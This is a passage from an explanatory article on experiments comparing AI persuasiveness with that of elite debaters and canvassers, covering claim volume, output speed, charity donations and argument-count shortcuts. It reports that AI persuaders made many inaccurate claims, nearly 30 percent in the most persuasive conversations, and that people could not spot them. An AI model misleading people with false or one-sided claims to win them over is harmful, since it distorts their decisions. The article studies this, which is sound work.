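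The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instruction and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. The models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those experiments compared AI models with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions with a human or an AI model, without learning which. The researchers gave the AI the information strategy that had worked best before.

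The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. Some had finished at the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
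|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses only the AI conversations from the coaching experiment, while the other rows pool AI's results across experiments. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind AI when compared only with the AI conversations from their own experiment. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI average.

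The coaching let debaters practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

### Slowing the AI down

AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. One condition limited the AI to human length and speed, averaging 55 words every 92 seconds. The AI then tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6).

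The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much. Since the researchers changed length and speed together, we can't tell how much each mattered.

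Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of claims adds the same amount. If the limits reduced persuasion only by reducing claims, then cutting claims from 37 to 12 lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving.

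The tie doesn't fit this pattern well. The reported increase after coaching implies that debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. At a loss of 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims, they should have finished about 3.6 points behind an AI that made 12. Their claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must have persuaded people in other ways. In a regression that held the number of claims constant and included the slowed-down AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

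The number of claims an AI makes therefore explains its lead over people better than it explains persuasion in general. With two-thirds fewer claims, the AI still kept about 70 percent of its persuasive effect.

The experiment's rules probably widened the gap, too. Human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send far more facts than a debater who has to type each one. The results also cover only written conversations between strangers, so a friend or someone speaking in person might be more persuasive.

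### Real money for a charity

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

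The AI was instructed to use concrete facts to explain what a donation achieves. This approach is closer to the statistics letter in the identifiable victim studies than to Rokia's story. No version of the AI told one child's story, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

Facts may not have produced the whole gain, either. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods they were asked about. The largest gap was for helping them form a plan to give, followed by building up from small commitments, which is closer to an entry in a bias catalog. But people who have just been persuaded may rate everything highly. The researchers didn't test a slower AI in this experiment, and their earlier work had found information-dense conversations less effective at getting people to take political action. About four and a half months later, neither the AI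 nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Why many claims might persuade

*How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* (Pozharliev, 2025) gives two traditional explanations for why more arguments are more persuasive. The extra arguments may give people more to consider, or people may apply a simple rule that more arguments make a better case.

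This looks like rational persuasion if people are weighing the content, and several results suggest they are. Most of the claims were accurate, facts worked better than psychological strategies, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

But good reasons can still be one-sided. The researchers chose which side the model argued, and it could presumably have found plenty of facts for the other side, so its listeners were much like the patient who hears only survival rates. People also had trouble spotting falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

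The evidence for a shortcut goes back to an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984). Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a graduation exam that would begin either the next year or ten years later, as the Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* explains. When the exam was ten years away and hardly affected them, nine arguments persuaded students more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak, according to a summary by the Rotman School of Management. When the exam would begin the next year, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak ones persuaded them less.

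*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a similar rule, that people treat a long message as a strong one. The effect may not be dependable, however. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 study that also compared nine arguments with three, found no significant overall effect of the number of arguments.

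Judging a proposal by the number of arguments for it can be sensible when arguments take effort to find. Suppose that human advocates can find nine arguments for 60 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. Someone who starts at even odds and hears nine arguments should put the odds that the proposal is good at 0.6 to 0.2, or three to one. If an AI model can find nine arguments for 95 percent of good and bad proposals alike, the odds stay even. The number of arguments is then uninformative, though their content may still be informative. A listener who doesn't notice this change and keeps relying on the number will be too confident that the proposal is good.

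Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the 2026 experiments. This doesn't show that people relied on the shortcut, because people who weigh every claim carefully will also believe a false one if they can't check it. An inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a weak argument, and neither Hackenburg study varied argument strength as Petty and Cacioppo did. AI also had a larger lead among people who knew less about the issue, who may have relied more on shortcuts or had more to learn.

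Chaiken (1980) found that changes of opinion lasted longer when they came from a message's content than when they came from who delivered it. If AI's advantage depends on a shortcut, its effect might therefore fade faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. These figures give no sign that AI's effect fades faster, but the human estimate is too uncertain to show that AI's effect lasts better.

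Both explanations concern what happens in the listener. Speed and volume are properties of the persuader, so a catalog of people's biases has no obvious place for them. The best evidence that they matter comes from slowing the AI down. The coaching result supports this, since debaters who could study the AI's replies still couldn't type fast enough to copy them. Speed and volume are compatible with either explanation, because an AI model may use them to give people more good reasons than a human could, to set off the shortcut more strongly, or to do both in the same conversation.

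Researchers could test whether people use the number of a chatbot's claims as a shortcut for judging its case by randomly varying the number and strength of those claims. If nine weak claims persuaded people more than three equally weak ones, the shortcut would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could also show some participants beforehand that the same chatbot can produce just as many claims for the other side. If this reduced the effect of a long list more than that of a short one, people had probably been treating the number of claims as evidence.
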